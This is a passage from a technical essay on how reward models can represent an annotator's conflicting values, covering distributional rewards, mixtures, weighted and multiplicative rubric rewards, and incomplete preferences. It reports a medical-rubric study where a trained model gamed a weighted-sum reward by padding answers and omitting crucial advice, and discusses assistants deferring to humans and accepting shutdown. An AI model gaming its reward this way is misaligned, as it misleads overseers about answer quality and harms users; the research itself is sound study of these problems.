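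Wang and colleagues ran this test on a version of the model trained on ratings. A second version learns from comparisons, which contain no ratings to add noise to, so it gives each winner an artificial score of 0.5 and each loser −0.5, alongside a Bradley-Terry loss. If all three pairs in the novel example were equally common, praise would receive 0.5 in 60 per cent of its comparisons and gentle criticism in 70 per cent. Both replies would then have two clusters, even though the value of gentle criticism to the annotator never changes. The clusters would reflect wins and losses against the other drafts rather than her frames.

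### Mixtures of whole reward functions

A mixture keeps several complete reward functions, each with a weight, instead of giving each answer its own distribution. For the annotator, one function with weight 0.6 could score all replies by kindness, and another with weight 0.4 could score them all by candour. The predicted share of choices for a over b is the total weight of the functions that score a above b. This gives the right figure for all three pairs. It also correctly predicts the choice between the two drafts of praise, because both functions score the better one higher.

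The difference is clearest for preferences that run in a circle, like those that arise when the annotator judges by kindness a third of the time, by candour a third and by brevity a third. Each reply then beats the next one in the circle two thirds of the time. A mixture of three functions reproduces this exactly. The Gaussian model can't produce a circle, because the reply with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Independent distributions of other shapes can produce one, but at least one of the three win rates must then be 62 per cent or lower.

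*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) developed such mixtures for disagreement between people. It calls a mixture ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the predicted and true shares of annotators who prefer the first answer in a pair is at most ε, averaged over pairs. For one annotator, the true share would be the share of her own judgements that favour the first answer.

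They prove that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough. A sampling argument shows why. If we draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error for a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers a. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions can bring the average error down to 0.01, however large the population. An annotator with two stable frames needs only two functions.

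Finding the functions is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated mixture, even for one prompt with known win rates, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their practical method adds reward models to the mixture one at a time, training each on the remaining error. These mixtures had lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking. A single ranking is a weak baseline, because it predicts unanimity for every pair and so has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60-40 split, where a Bradley-Terry model could predict 60 per cent.

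Many different mixtures can fit the same comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues don't claim to recover the true one. In the novel example, though, only one mixture of rankings fits, because the annotator never prefers the blunt verdict to gentle criticism and she prefers praise to each of them at the same rate. That mixture contains exactly her kind ranking and her candid ranking. But the random picker, who has no frames, would again look the same in the comparisons and get the same mixture.

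A further result shows that developers can remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best single function does, with a limited loss of calibration. This is sensible protection against extreme views in a crowd, but in a model of one person it could delete a rare frame that matters. If a concern about safety governs 5 per cent of an annotator's judgements and reverses her usual preferences, the reward function for safety disagrees with 95 per cent of her verdicts and would look like an outlier, while her usual function disagrees with only 5 per cent.

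### Conflict or too little data?

A reward model may also be uncertain because its training data included few similar answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their distributions represent hidden context, not this kind of uncertainty, so the distributions may stay wide even with unlimited data. A trained network does not automatically separate the effects of hidden context from those of limited data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a wide distribution as a sign of both low model confidence and divided annotators.

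Results from the diffusion model suggest that the spread in its scores partly reflects ignorance. Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks such as mathematics and programming and discarded the 30 per cent of decisions where its scores overlapped most. Accuracy on the rest was 2.8 percentage points higher on average than on the full set. Values have little bearing on whether a mathematical answer is correct, so the overlap there probably came from gaps in what the model had learned.

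A developer can separate the two sources by training several distributional models on different samples of the data. For any answer,

total variance = average variance within the models + variance of their means.

Suppose three models predict mean rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a reply with praise, each with a standard deviation of 2. For a reply on an unfamiliar subject, they predict means of −1.4, 1.0 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both replies have a total standard deviation of about 2. Nearly all the variance for the praise reply is within each model's distribution, and more comparisons from the same annotator would not remove it. For the unfamiliar subject, nearly all the variance comes from differences between the models' means, which more comparisons should bring together.

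This calculation requires the models to share a scale, so the developer would first need anchors or a similar device. She would also have to check the variance that remains within the models, since random guessing by the annotator produces it too.

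## What changes when the reward is a list of scores instead of one?

A wide score distribution shows that an annotator's verdicts on a reply vary, but not which of her values cause the variation. A multi-objective reward model scores each reply separately on each named value. In the novel example, the (kindness, candour) scores would be (10, 0) for warm praise, (1, 1) for gentle criticism and (0, 0.5) for the blunt verdict. The friend will still get only one reply, so someone has to set a rule for choosing between replies based on these scores. That person, who is rarely the annotator, decides how her conflict is resolved.

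Askell and colleagues drew an early distinction between conflicts within one human, as when an assistant can't be honest with someone without hurting her feelings, and conflicts between humans, as when it can't help one person build a bomb without harming others. They thought conflicts of the first kind would be "merely superficial" if honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness all reduced to one coherent condition, such as the person's best interests. But even then, an annotator who can't decide whether her friend is better off encouraged or corrected would be torn over what the friend's best interests are.

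### Training on named criteria

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They added a layer with five outputs to a language model and trained it to minimise the squared difference between outputs and ratings. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the same approach with 19 criteria from eight datasets to build ArmoRM. Both models keep the criteria separate but average the ratings within each one, because a least-squares fit predicts average ratings.

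Both models learned from many people's ratings, and the HelpSteer2 team worked to remove disagreement among raters. At least three people rated each response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. They then dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, although they recognised that such differences can reflect individual preferences. Filtering one annotator's repeated ratings this way would delete the cases where her ratings conflict most.

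Scores with different names can still contain nearly the same information. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. Separate ratings for kindness and candour would be useful here only if the annotator could judge each one without letting her overall impression affect it.

### Choosing without weights

One reply dominates another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. A reply is Pareto optimal, or undominated, if no available reply dominates it. Gentle criticism dominates the blunt verdict because the annotator rated it both kinder and more candid. Praise and gentle criticism are both Pareto optimal.

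A developer can therefore discard the blunt verdict without deciding how much kindness matters. In standard training, that verdict determined which of the other two replies ranked higher, but it has no such influence with a fixed list of scores.

Ruling out dominated replies usually leaves several to choose from. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of how to allocate donated livers. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They identified the undominated policies and left the choice among them to policymakers. When a model drafts letters, no such group is available to make the choice for each one. Two undominated replies may also still be comparable, since a person may clearly prefer one of them.

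### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Most developers add the scores up. In Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the basic formula for a reward built from several criteria is

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · sₖ(x, y),

where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. If kindness has weight w and candour has weight 1 − w, praise scores 10w and gentle criticism scores 1, so praise wins whenever w is above 0.1. Multiplying the candour scores by twenty raises that threshold to 0.69. "Equal weights" therefore has no fixed meaning.

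A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise whatever the weights. Suppose for another letter the policy can send a kind reply scored (1, 0), a candid reply scored (0, 1) or a mixed reply scored (0.4, 0.4). None of them dominates another. With weight w on the first score and 1 − w on the second, their sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the mixed reply never has the highest sum. A developer could try every weight without learning that some annotators would choose the mixed reply.

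The result changes if the policy may choose at random. Tossing a fair coin between the kind and candid replies gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which dominate (0.4, 0.4). The mixed reply is then no longer Pareto optimal by average score, so it no longer matters that the weighted sum never selects it. More generally, when a policy may use any probabilities, the averages it can achieve form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. For every undominated point in such a set, there are weights under which no other point scores higher.

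However, those weights may not determine a single policy. With equal weights, the kind reply, the candid reply and every lottery between them score 0.5. Even under a lottery, each friend receives one letter, scored (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the annotator wants some kindness and some candour in every letter, only the mixed reply works.

The penalty for departing from the reference policy makes the trained policy random. If the weights are equal, β = 0.1 and the reference policy sends the three replies equally often, the trained policy sends the mixed reply about 16 per cent of the time and each of the others about 42 per cent. No choice of weights makes the mixed reply the most likely of the three.

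### Where the weights come from

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often built multi-criterion rewards from rubrics, which list criteria for an AI judge to check. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding or averaging the judge's scores as the default. The paper reports that weights may come from the rubric's designers, preference data, correlations between criteria or adjustments during training.

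In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt and label them by importance. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those for avoiding a pitfall 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

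For the novel, such a rubric might list "names the main weakness" as essential and "acknowledges the friend's effort" as important. Praise would then score 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, and a blunt verdict that names the weakness would score 0.59. Swapping the labels would reverse their order. Gentle criticism would meet both criteria and win under any positive weights, even though praise would win under most of those weights with the annotator's original values. Marking each criterion as met or unmet removes the large gap in kindness between praise and gentle criticism, so the format affects the result before anyone sets a weight.

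Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving an AI judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. This was their strongest method overall, and they didn't have to choose numerical weights for the criteria. But the judge then weighs the criteria itself, and a developer can't tell from the rating what weights it used.

ArmoRM, an earlier system, uses a small network to set the weights for each prompt. The network divides a total weight of 1 among the criteria, so safety can count for more when a prompt is likely to lead to dangerous answers. This would suit an annotator who has settled that candour matters more for professional writers than for hobbyists. If her conflict is unresolved, however, the weights average the competing scores again. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the network on ten datasets of ordinary comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. To match our annotator's 60 per cent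 preference for praise over gentle criticism, with the original values and no further scaling, the network would have to give kindness a weight of 0.14, which she has never endorsed.

Even weights a developer chooses deliberately may not have the intended effect. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the average score the judge gives to responses that meet the criterion, minus the average for those that do not. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain. If the gain is 4 for kindness and 1 for candour, equal stated weights make kindness count four times as much as candour.

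Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every gain was equal, but the share of response groups they could rank entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent in one test. This was partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. They also defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each response met, which assumes that all criteria matter equally. Their alternative limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses. This protects against extreme scores from an unreliable judge, but it would also limit the influence of a value that the annotator holds strongly for good reason.

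A developer could ask the annotator how to weight her ratings. If she has a settled priority, the weighted sum would then represent it fairly. Otherwise, the weights she gives may depend on whichever value is on her mind, just as her verdicts do. Keeping her separate ratings at least lets someone change the weights later without collecting new data, which a single fitted score does not allow. But during training the policy receives only the total, so with equal weights, a kind but evasive letter can earn as much as a candid but harsh one.

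*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) also criticises sums for giving different patterns of verdicts the same reward. It instead treats the pattern as evidence about one underlying quality, using a statistical model with two parameters for each criterion. The method assumes that meeting any criterion is evidence of that quality. This is reasonable for parts of a correct medical answer, but it would put kindness and candour back on one scale.

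### Limits and products instead of sums

Summing the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on weighted medical rubrics. An AI judge scored the model on coverage, using detailed criteria for each case, and on appropriateness, using criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training.

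| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum earned points for easy additions and could bury or omit the crucial advice. Told that a baby had a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. The researchers then grouped the criteria, gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it, and added conditions that would void that credit. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum had caused part of the loss. Even with the full method, appropriateness stayed well below its level before training.

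The study concerns medical standards rather than one person's divided values, but an annotator might also think that no amount of kindness can make up for deceiving a friend. A group of criteria that required both kindness and candour would favour gentle criticism. But if no available reply met both requirements, every reply would score zero, and the scores would provide no basis for preferring one over another during training.

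Another approach sets a limit on one criterion and maximises another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harm. It describes training a policy to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a threshold d. The training objective is

E[r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d)],

where the algorithm adjusts the penalty λ as training proceeds. The developer doesn't set λ, but she does set d, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes as a predefined safety threshold.

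A limit on average candour lets some letters fall below it. Suppose the policy choosing among the three letters must maximise kindness while keeping average candour at 0.3 or more. It does best by sending the kind reply 70 per cent of the time and the candid reply 30 per cent. The penalty settles at 1, where those two replies tie, so the limit determines how often to send each. An annotator who wants no friend misled needs a stricter rule that every letter must score at least 0.3 for candour, and under that rule the policy would always send the mixed reply.

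Later methods enforce such limits differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the 2023 method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to respect its limit, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. With both methods, someone still has to decide which criterion to limit and where to set the limit.

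For prompts that raise safety concerns, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A severely unsafe answer gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Applied to the three letters, this rule gives the mixed reply the highest reward, 0.16, and the other two zero.

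Multiplying the scores together also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying every candour score by twenty multiplies every product by twenty and leaves their order unchanged. But the order now depends on where each scale has its zero. In the novel example, gentle criticism has a product of 1 and praise has a product of 0. Adding one point to every candour score changes these products to 2 and 10, which reverses their order. OpenAI defines a zero for safety as a severe or definitive violation of its written policy, but an annotator's zero for candour may not have a definite meaning.

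### Conflicts that the list leaves out

The list can preserve a conflict only if it includes a score for each side. Suppose the annotator also cares about brevity, and the blunt verdict is the shortest draft. It is then Pareto optimal, because no other draft is at least as good on all three criteria. A developer who scored only kindness and candour would have discarded it as inferior.

Writing criteria for each prompt reduces this problem. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked worse than lists written for individual prompts, because it missed requirements specific to the case. But a language model wrote those lists too, and they may omit the considerations a particular annotator is torn between. The policy can also ignore anything missing from the list without losing reward. In evaluations of the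 medical rubrics, adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer barely changed its reward, because no criterion forbade it.

Sometimes the conflict is within a single criterion. The annotator might call praise helpful because her friend asked for encouragement, and unhelpful because it won't improve the novel. Yuan and colleagues make a similar distinction within OpenAI's helpfulness score, between direct helpfulness, which means doing the task the user stated, and indirect helpfulness, which means supporting the user's underlying well-being and goals through alternatives or a well-explained refusal. A response gets a high score if it does well on either. Two very different responses can therefore get the same score, which wouldn't show that an annotator was torn between them.

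A developer could split helpfulness into those two criteria, but the parts may be contested too. Askell and colleagues note that honesty includes both stating only true things and not causing false beliefs, which can conflict. A letter that mentions only the chapter's real strengths says nothing false, but it may leave the friend believing the chapter is good. Askell and colleagues would choose between the two conceptions by asking which is more helpful and harmless, so the annotator would have to rely on the criteria she was already unsure about.

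The distributional models from the previous section could help here, because they don't require anyone to name a conflict in advance. A developer could give each criterion a distribution of scores instead of one score. If the annotator's helpfulness ratings for the same reply varied widely, the developer would have a reason to ask her what she means by helpfulness.

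## Can a reward model leave two options unranked?

A reward model that gives each reply a single score ranks every pair, because either one reply scores higher or the two tie. An annotator torn between a reply that praises warmly and one that criticizes gently may prefer neither without considering them equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete, and a reward model can represent them only by leaving the two replies unranked.

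### Sartre's student

In Jean-Paul Sartre's classic example, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his mother. Wang uses the case to argue that a choice can be hard even for someone who knows all the facts. Even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he would still have to decide how much each matters. A minority of philosophers disagree and think such choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better.

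Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether the student finds the two options equally good. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he thought. If the options had been equally good before, he should now prefer to fight, so if he still has no preference, they were not equal. Wang calls such options incommensurable, and other writers call them incomparable.

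A developer could try the test on the annotator by correcting a clumsy sentence in the letter of praise, so that she prefers the corrected letter to the original. If she had thought the original praise and the gentle criticism equally good, she should now prefer the corrected praise to the criticism. If she still can't choose, she had no ranking of the original pair. The test only works if the interface lets her say she can't choose, since a forced choice would hide the result.

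### Why one score is not enough

A reward model gives the original praise a score r(P), the corrected praise r(P⁺) and gentle criticism r(G). The annotator has no preference between gentle criticism and either version of the praise. If that means equal scores, then r(P) = r(G) and r(P⁺) = r(G), so r(P) = r(P⁺). But the annotator prefers the corrected praise to the original, which requires r(P⁺) > r(P). No set of scores can meet all three conditions.

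A developer might keep a single score for each option but ignore small gaps. Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule in which a person prefers one option only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold σ, because she can't discern smaller differences. With σ = 1, scores of −0.6 for the original praise, 0 for gentle criticism and 0.6 for the corrected praise fit the annotator's answers. The two letters of praise differ by 1.2, and each is within 1 of the criticism. So an annotator can pass the small-improvement test only because she can't discern small differences.

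Correcting the letter of criticism as well can rule this out. Call the result G⁺, and suppose that she prefers it to G but has no preference between either letter of praise and either letter of criticism. For any scores,

[r(P⁺) − r(P)] + [r(G⁺) − r(G)] = [r(P⁺) − r(G)] + [r(G⁺) − r(P)].

Both gaps on the left exceed σ, so the left side exceeds 2σ. At least one gap on the right must then exceed σ, which means she would prefer the corrected praise to the original criticism, or the corrected criticism to the original praise. She does neither, so a single score can't represent her preferences even with a threshold.

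### Ranking only where every function agrees

A reward model can leave two options unranked if it keeps several utility functions and ranks one reply above another only when that reply scores higher on every function. For the annotator, one function could hold her scores for kindness and the other her scores for candour. Gentle criticism ranks above the blunt verdict because it scores higher on both, while praise is unranked against either of them. Correcting a letter raises its score on both functions, so each corrected letter ranks above its original but remains unranked against the letters of the other kind.

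This rule uses only the order of the replies within each function, so multiplying every candour value by twenty doesn't change the ranking, as it can with an average or weighted sum. The annotator's choices within each frame are enough to determine the ranking, and nobody has to decide how much kindness is worth a unit of candour.

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) explains that this representation works for any finite set of options, as long as the preferences among them don't run in a circle. There is always a set of utility functions that all rank one option above another exactly when it is preferred. The smallest number of functions needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the three replies about the novel.

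Wentworth contrasts this with a "weak" utility function, a single set of numbers that matches every preference a person has and ranks all other pairs of options arbitrarily. The annotator's only firm ranking is gentle criticism above the blunt verdict, so a weak utility function could put praise first, second or last. A developer who saw only one such function couldn't tell which of its rankings the annotator held.

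The ranking doesn't determine which reply to send. Benavoli and colleagues give two rules for narrowing the choice. One keeps every option that no other option beats on all the functions, and the other keeps only options that come first on at least one function. The second is close to the approach of the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose book *Hard Choices* (1986) is about decisions people make while a conflict between their values is unresolved. Levi treats an option as admissible if it is best on some valuation the person has not ruled out.

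The two rules treat compromises differently. In the earlier example, the kind reply scored (1, 0), the candid reply (0, 1) and the mixed reply (0.4, 0.4). The first rule keeps all three, but the second discards the mixed reply because neither function ranks it first. The second rule would still discard it if the set included every weighted average of the two functions, because none ranks it first.

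Wang summarises a different account by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a choice is hard when the values behind each option are similar in importance but have no precise exchange rate, so a person's reasons don't settle it. She calls this parity and distinguishes it from incomparability and indeterminacy. She thinks picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never intrinsically permissible. Wang disagrees. He would happily toss a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if he found them incomparable, but not in a case like the student's. A set of utility functions leaves the options unranked in both cases and doesn't record whether a coin toss would be acceptable.

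### Three relations that look alike to an optimiser

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify incomparable options. For an agent that maximises one overall reward, the argument is that a single reward function presupposes complete preferences.

The alternative is for the agent to list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no other option dominates. Wang objects that two options can both be Pareto optimal whether a person clearly prefers one, finds them equally good, or finds them incomparable. His example of a clear preference is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The cake is better in one respect, but nobody would hesitate to prevent the Holocaust. In the other two cases, one shopper might find one apple and seven oranges just as good as three apples and four oranges, while another might find the same two bundles incomparable.

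The same problem arises with the novel. Praise and gentle criticism are both Pareto optimal for the torn annotator, but also for one who decided years ago that kindness comes first with friends. Each function in a conflict-preserving reward must therefore represent an overall verdict that the annotator regards as open to her after taking every consideration into account, not just a score on one criterion. Her values under kindness and candour qualify only if she would defend judging the letter by either one.

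Wang also rejects detecting hard choices from the spread of an agent's probabilities, because an even split between two options could come from incomparability, equality or a lack of information. He grants that a language model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find hard. But behavioural data rarely show whether someone found two options incomparable, found them equal or was uncertain, and he doubts that most people could label the difference reliably.

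His claim that all current AI agents face this problem seems too strong if it is about what machine learning can represent. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utility functions who could keep more than one option from each set. When offered options 2.8 and 6.8, she kept only 6.8, which was better on both functions. When offered 5.2 and 6.8, she kept both, because 6.8 was slightly better on the first function (9.47 against 9.10) but much worse on the second (3.05 against 8.88). From 100 such choices among 60 options, a probabilistic model recovered both functions up to order-preserving changes of scale.

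But the method depends on assuming that no two options ever have equal utility, which supports Wang's point about data. Under that assumption, the model can infer a conflict whenever the simulated person keeps both options. A real annotator who kept two letters might just think them equally good. Developers can build a reward model that leaves options unranked, but they would need more than her choices, such as a small-improvement test, to know when it should.

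### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang proposes an untested remedy, which he describes as conceptual. An agent would contain several reward models, each adding up the same criteria with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard.

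The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one of the permissible rankings.

Suppose three reward models give kindness weights of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.2, and put the rest of the weight on candour. Praise scores 0.5, 1.2 and 2, while gentle criticism scores 1 every time. The models disagree about which is better, so the choice is hard. If a small correction raises the kindness of the praise from 10 to 11, its scores become 0.55, 1.32 and 2.2. The models still disagree, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. For the annotator who settled on kindness long ago, the permissible weights might run from 0.3 to 0.7. Praise would then score between 3 and 7, beating criticism under every permissible weight. A list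 of Pareto-optimal options would miss this difference, because it would include both praise and criticism in both cases.

However, the weights make the result depend on units again. Multiplying the candour values by twenty gives gentle criticism a score of 14.3 at a weight of 0.3 and 6.7 at a weight of 0.7, against 3 and 7 for praise. The settled annotator now appears torn, although none of her judgements has changed. Her permissible weights have to change with the units, and someone has to determine them. The width of their range affects how many choices count as hard, from almost none if it is too narrow to almost all if it is too wide.

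The range also ends abruptly. With the first three weights, every model prefers praise once its kindness value exceeds 20, but the choice is hard at 19.9. An annotator's uncertainty about how to weigh her values is unlikely to stop at such an exact point. The ensemble can also rarely treat two replies as equally good. Two models with different weights can both rate two replies as tied only if the replies have identical scores for kindness and for candour. If the annotator thought a slightly kinder letter and a slightly more candid one were equally good, the ensemble would class the choice as hard.

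Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which assumes that one correct set of weights exists and protects against not knowing it. In his ensemble there is no correct set. A developer can't observe this difference in the output, because reward models trained on different samples of data also disagree when those samples contain too few examples. So the developer would have to get the weights from the annotator's considered judgements instead of relying on whatever disagreement training produces.

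### Does safe AI need incomplete preferences?

Benavoli and colleagues argue that it does, using the assistance game, a model in which an AI assistant can carry out a new plan, keep the current one or defer to a person. If the assistant defers, the person either allows the new plan or switches the assistant off. The assistant's payoff is the person's utility, which the assistant estimates from her past choices.

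Suppose first that she has one utility function. The current plan is worth 0 to her, and the assistant thinks the new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. Carrying out the new plan is worth 1 on average. If she never errs, deferring to her is worth 1.5 on average, because she allows the plan when it is worth 3 and stops it when it is worth −1. But Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never the best choice if the assistant already knows her utilities and she sometimes makes mistakes.

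They then give the person two utility functions and force her to choose. They assume that she combines the functions with a weight w on the first, and that w varies a little each time around an average t with standard deviation τ. Write d₁ and d₂ for the differences between options x and y on the two functions. The chance that she picks x is approximately

Φ( [t · d₁ + (1 − t) · d₂] / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) ),

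where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Take praise against gentle criticism, where d₁ is 9 for kindness and d₂ is −1 for candour. With t = 0.11 and τ = 0.04, the number inside Φ is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so she picks praise 60 per cent of the time. She picks gentle criticism over the blunt verdict practically every time, because no weight would favour the blunt verdict.

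These figures match those for the annotator who switches between frames, but the two mechanisms give different results when praise is compared with the blunt verdict. The formula gives praise a 94 per cent chance of being picked, whereas she picks it 60 per cent of the time. A developer could use that comparison to find out whether an annotator wavers over a weight or changes her standard entirely.

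When a person is forced to choose between options she finds incomparable, her choices look like errors to an assistant that assumes she has a single utility function. If that assistant also has no uncertainty about her utilities, it has no reason to defer to her, even though she is fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because annotators can't report that two answers are incomparable. If the person can report this, and the assistant compares outcomes on each of her utility functions separately, no other action dominates deferring to her, provided she doesn't make mistakes.

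Even with this guarantee, representing the conflict doesn't by itself make the assistant ask. Suppose the current plan is to send gentle criticism and the new plan is to send praise. If the assistant defers, then under the model's assumptions a person who can't rank the letters keeps the current plan, and the outcome is (1, 1). If the assistant sends praise without asking, the outcome is (10, 0). Neither outcome dominates the other, so the theorem allows the assistant to go ahead. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided assistant takes no action, but that is a further rule about what to do when options are unranked.

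They use strict priorities for the separate problem of getting an AI system to accept shutdown, so obeying a shutdown instruction outranks any amount of success at the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences instead, and his proposal led other researchers to ask whether an agent with such preferences would keep them.

### A committee with vetoes

Economists and philosophers often defend complete preferences by arguing that anyone without a utility function can lose money and gain nothing. This is true of someone with circular preferences, who will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option she started with.

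Wentworth's 2019 post shows that incomplete preferences need not have this defect. He imagines a committee that changes its pizza only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. It never accepts a swap that makes any member worse off, so no series of swaps can return it to its original pizza at a loss.

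The option the committee ends up with therefore depends on the one it had first. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, since an indifferent committee would swap back and forth freely. A policy that revised its drafts in the same way would keep whichever it had started with, praise or gentle criticism.

### How the committee gains from a contract

Wentworth later withdrew part of this argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with vetoes can't be exploited but misses gains that every member would welcome. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and get three chances to swap it for another at random. The friends swap only if both prefer the new topping.

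John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No single utility function fits these joint preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni while ranking pepperoni above mushroom.

The friends could sign a contract. John agrees to stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees, with some probability, to stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probability so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings, David's probability is two thirds.

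| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Final chance with vetoes | Final chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and leaves everything else the same. Each friend's average utility rises from 207/64 to 210/64, or from about 3.23 to 3.28.

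Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this, calling preferences strongly incomplete if the committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Some random contract then shifts probability from A to B. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, the options fall into groups that one utility function can rank. So a committee that keeps taking such gains will end up acting like a single agent with complete preferences.

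The annotator's preferences are strongly incomplete, with the blunt verdict as A, gentle criticism as B and praise as C. A policy that received drafts one at a time, and rejected any that scored lower than its current draft on either function, might get stuck with the blunt verdict when it could have reached gentle criticism by first accepting praise. But a policy that sees all three drafts at once can discard the blunt verdict immediately, which leaves nothing for a contract to improve.

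### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David look only one swap ahead when they trade but plan further ahead when they sign a contract, which is inconsistent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or the training process could supply the foresight instead. They also assume that the friends agree about which offers are likely. If David expected many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John did, there might be no contract both would sign, because that swap leaves David worse off and John better off. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open which contract the friends would choose when several would help, so bargaining could break down.

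The contract is also harder to justify for a single annotator. John and David can each consent to it because each expects to gain, but an annotator's two frames are not people who can consent. The annotator herself might refuse to let chance decide when candour gives way to kindness, so a policy that completed its preferences this way would settle her conflict without her consent.

The main published objection concerns the veto rule. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* agrees that an agent using the rule can miss sure gains, but points out that there are other ways to act on incomplete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops one called Dynamic Strong Maximality, in which the agent considers whole plans instead of single swaps. It may follow any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. The post includes proofs that such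 an agent avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty, without completing its preferences.

The annotator's values for a letter to a hobbyist are (10, 0) for a kind reply and (0, 1) for a candid one. For a letter to a friend about to approach publishers, they are (1, 0) and (0, 10). Neither letter has a best reply. But if values within each frame add up across letters, a candid reply to the hobbyist and a kind one to the friend approaching publishers total (1, 1), while the reverse totals (10, 10). An agent that chose each reply arbitrarily could end up with the (1, 1) plan, even though the (10, 10) plan dominates it. An agent that compares plans would rule out the (1, 1) plan and could still choose freely among two kind replies, two candid replies, and the (10, 10) plan.

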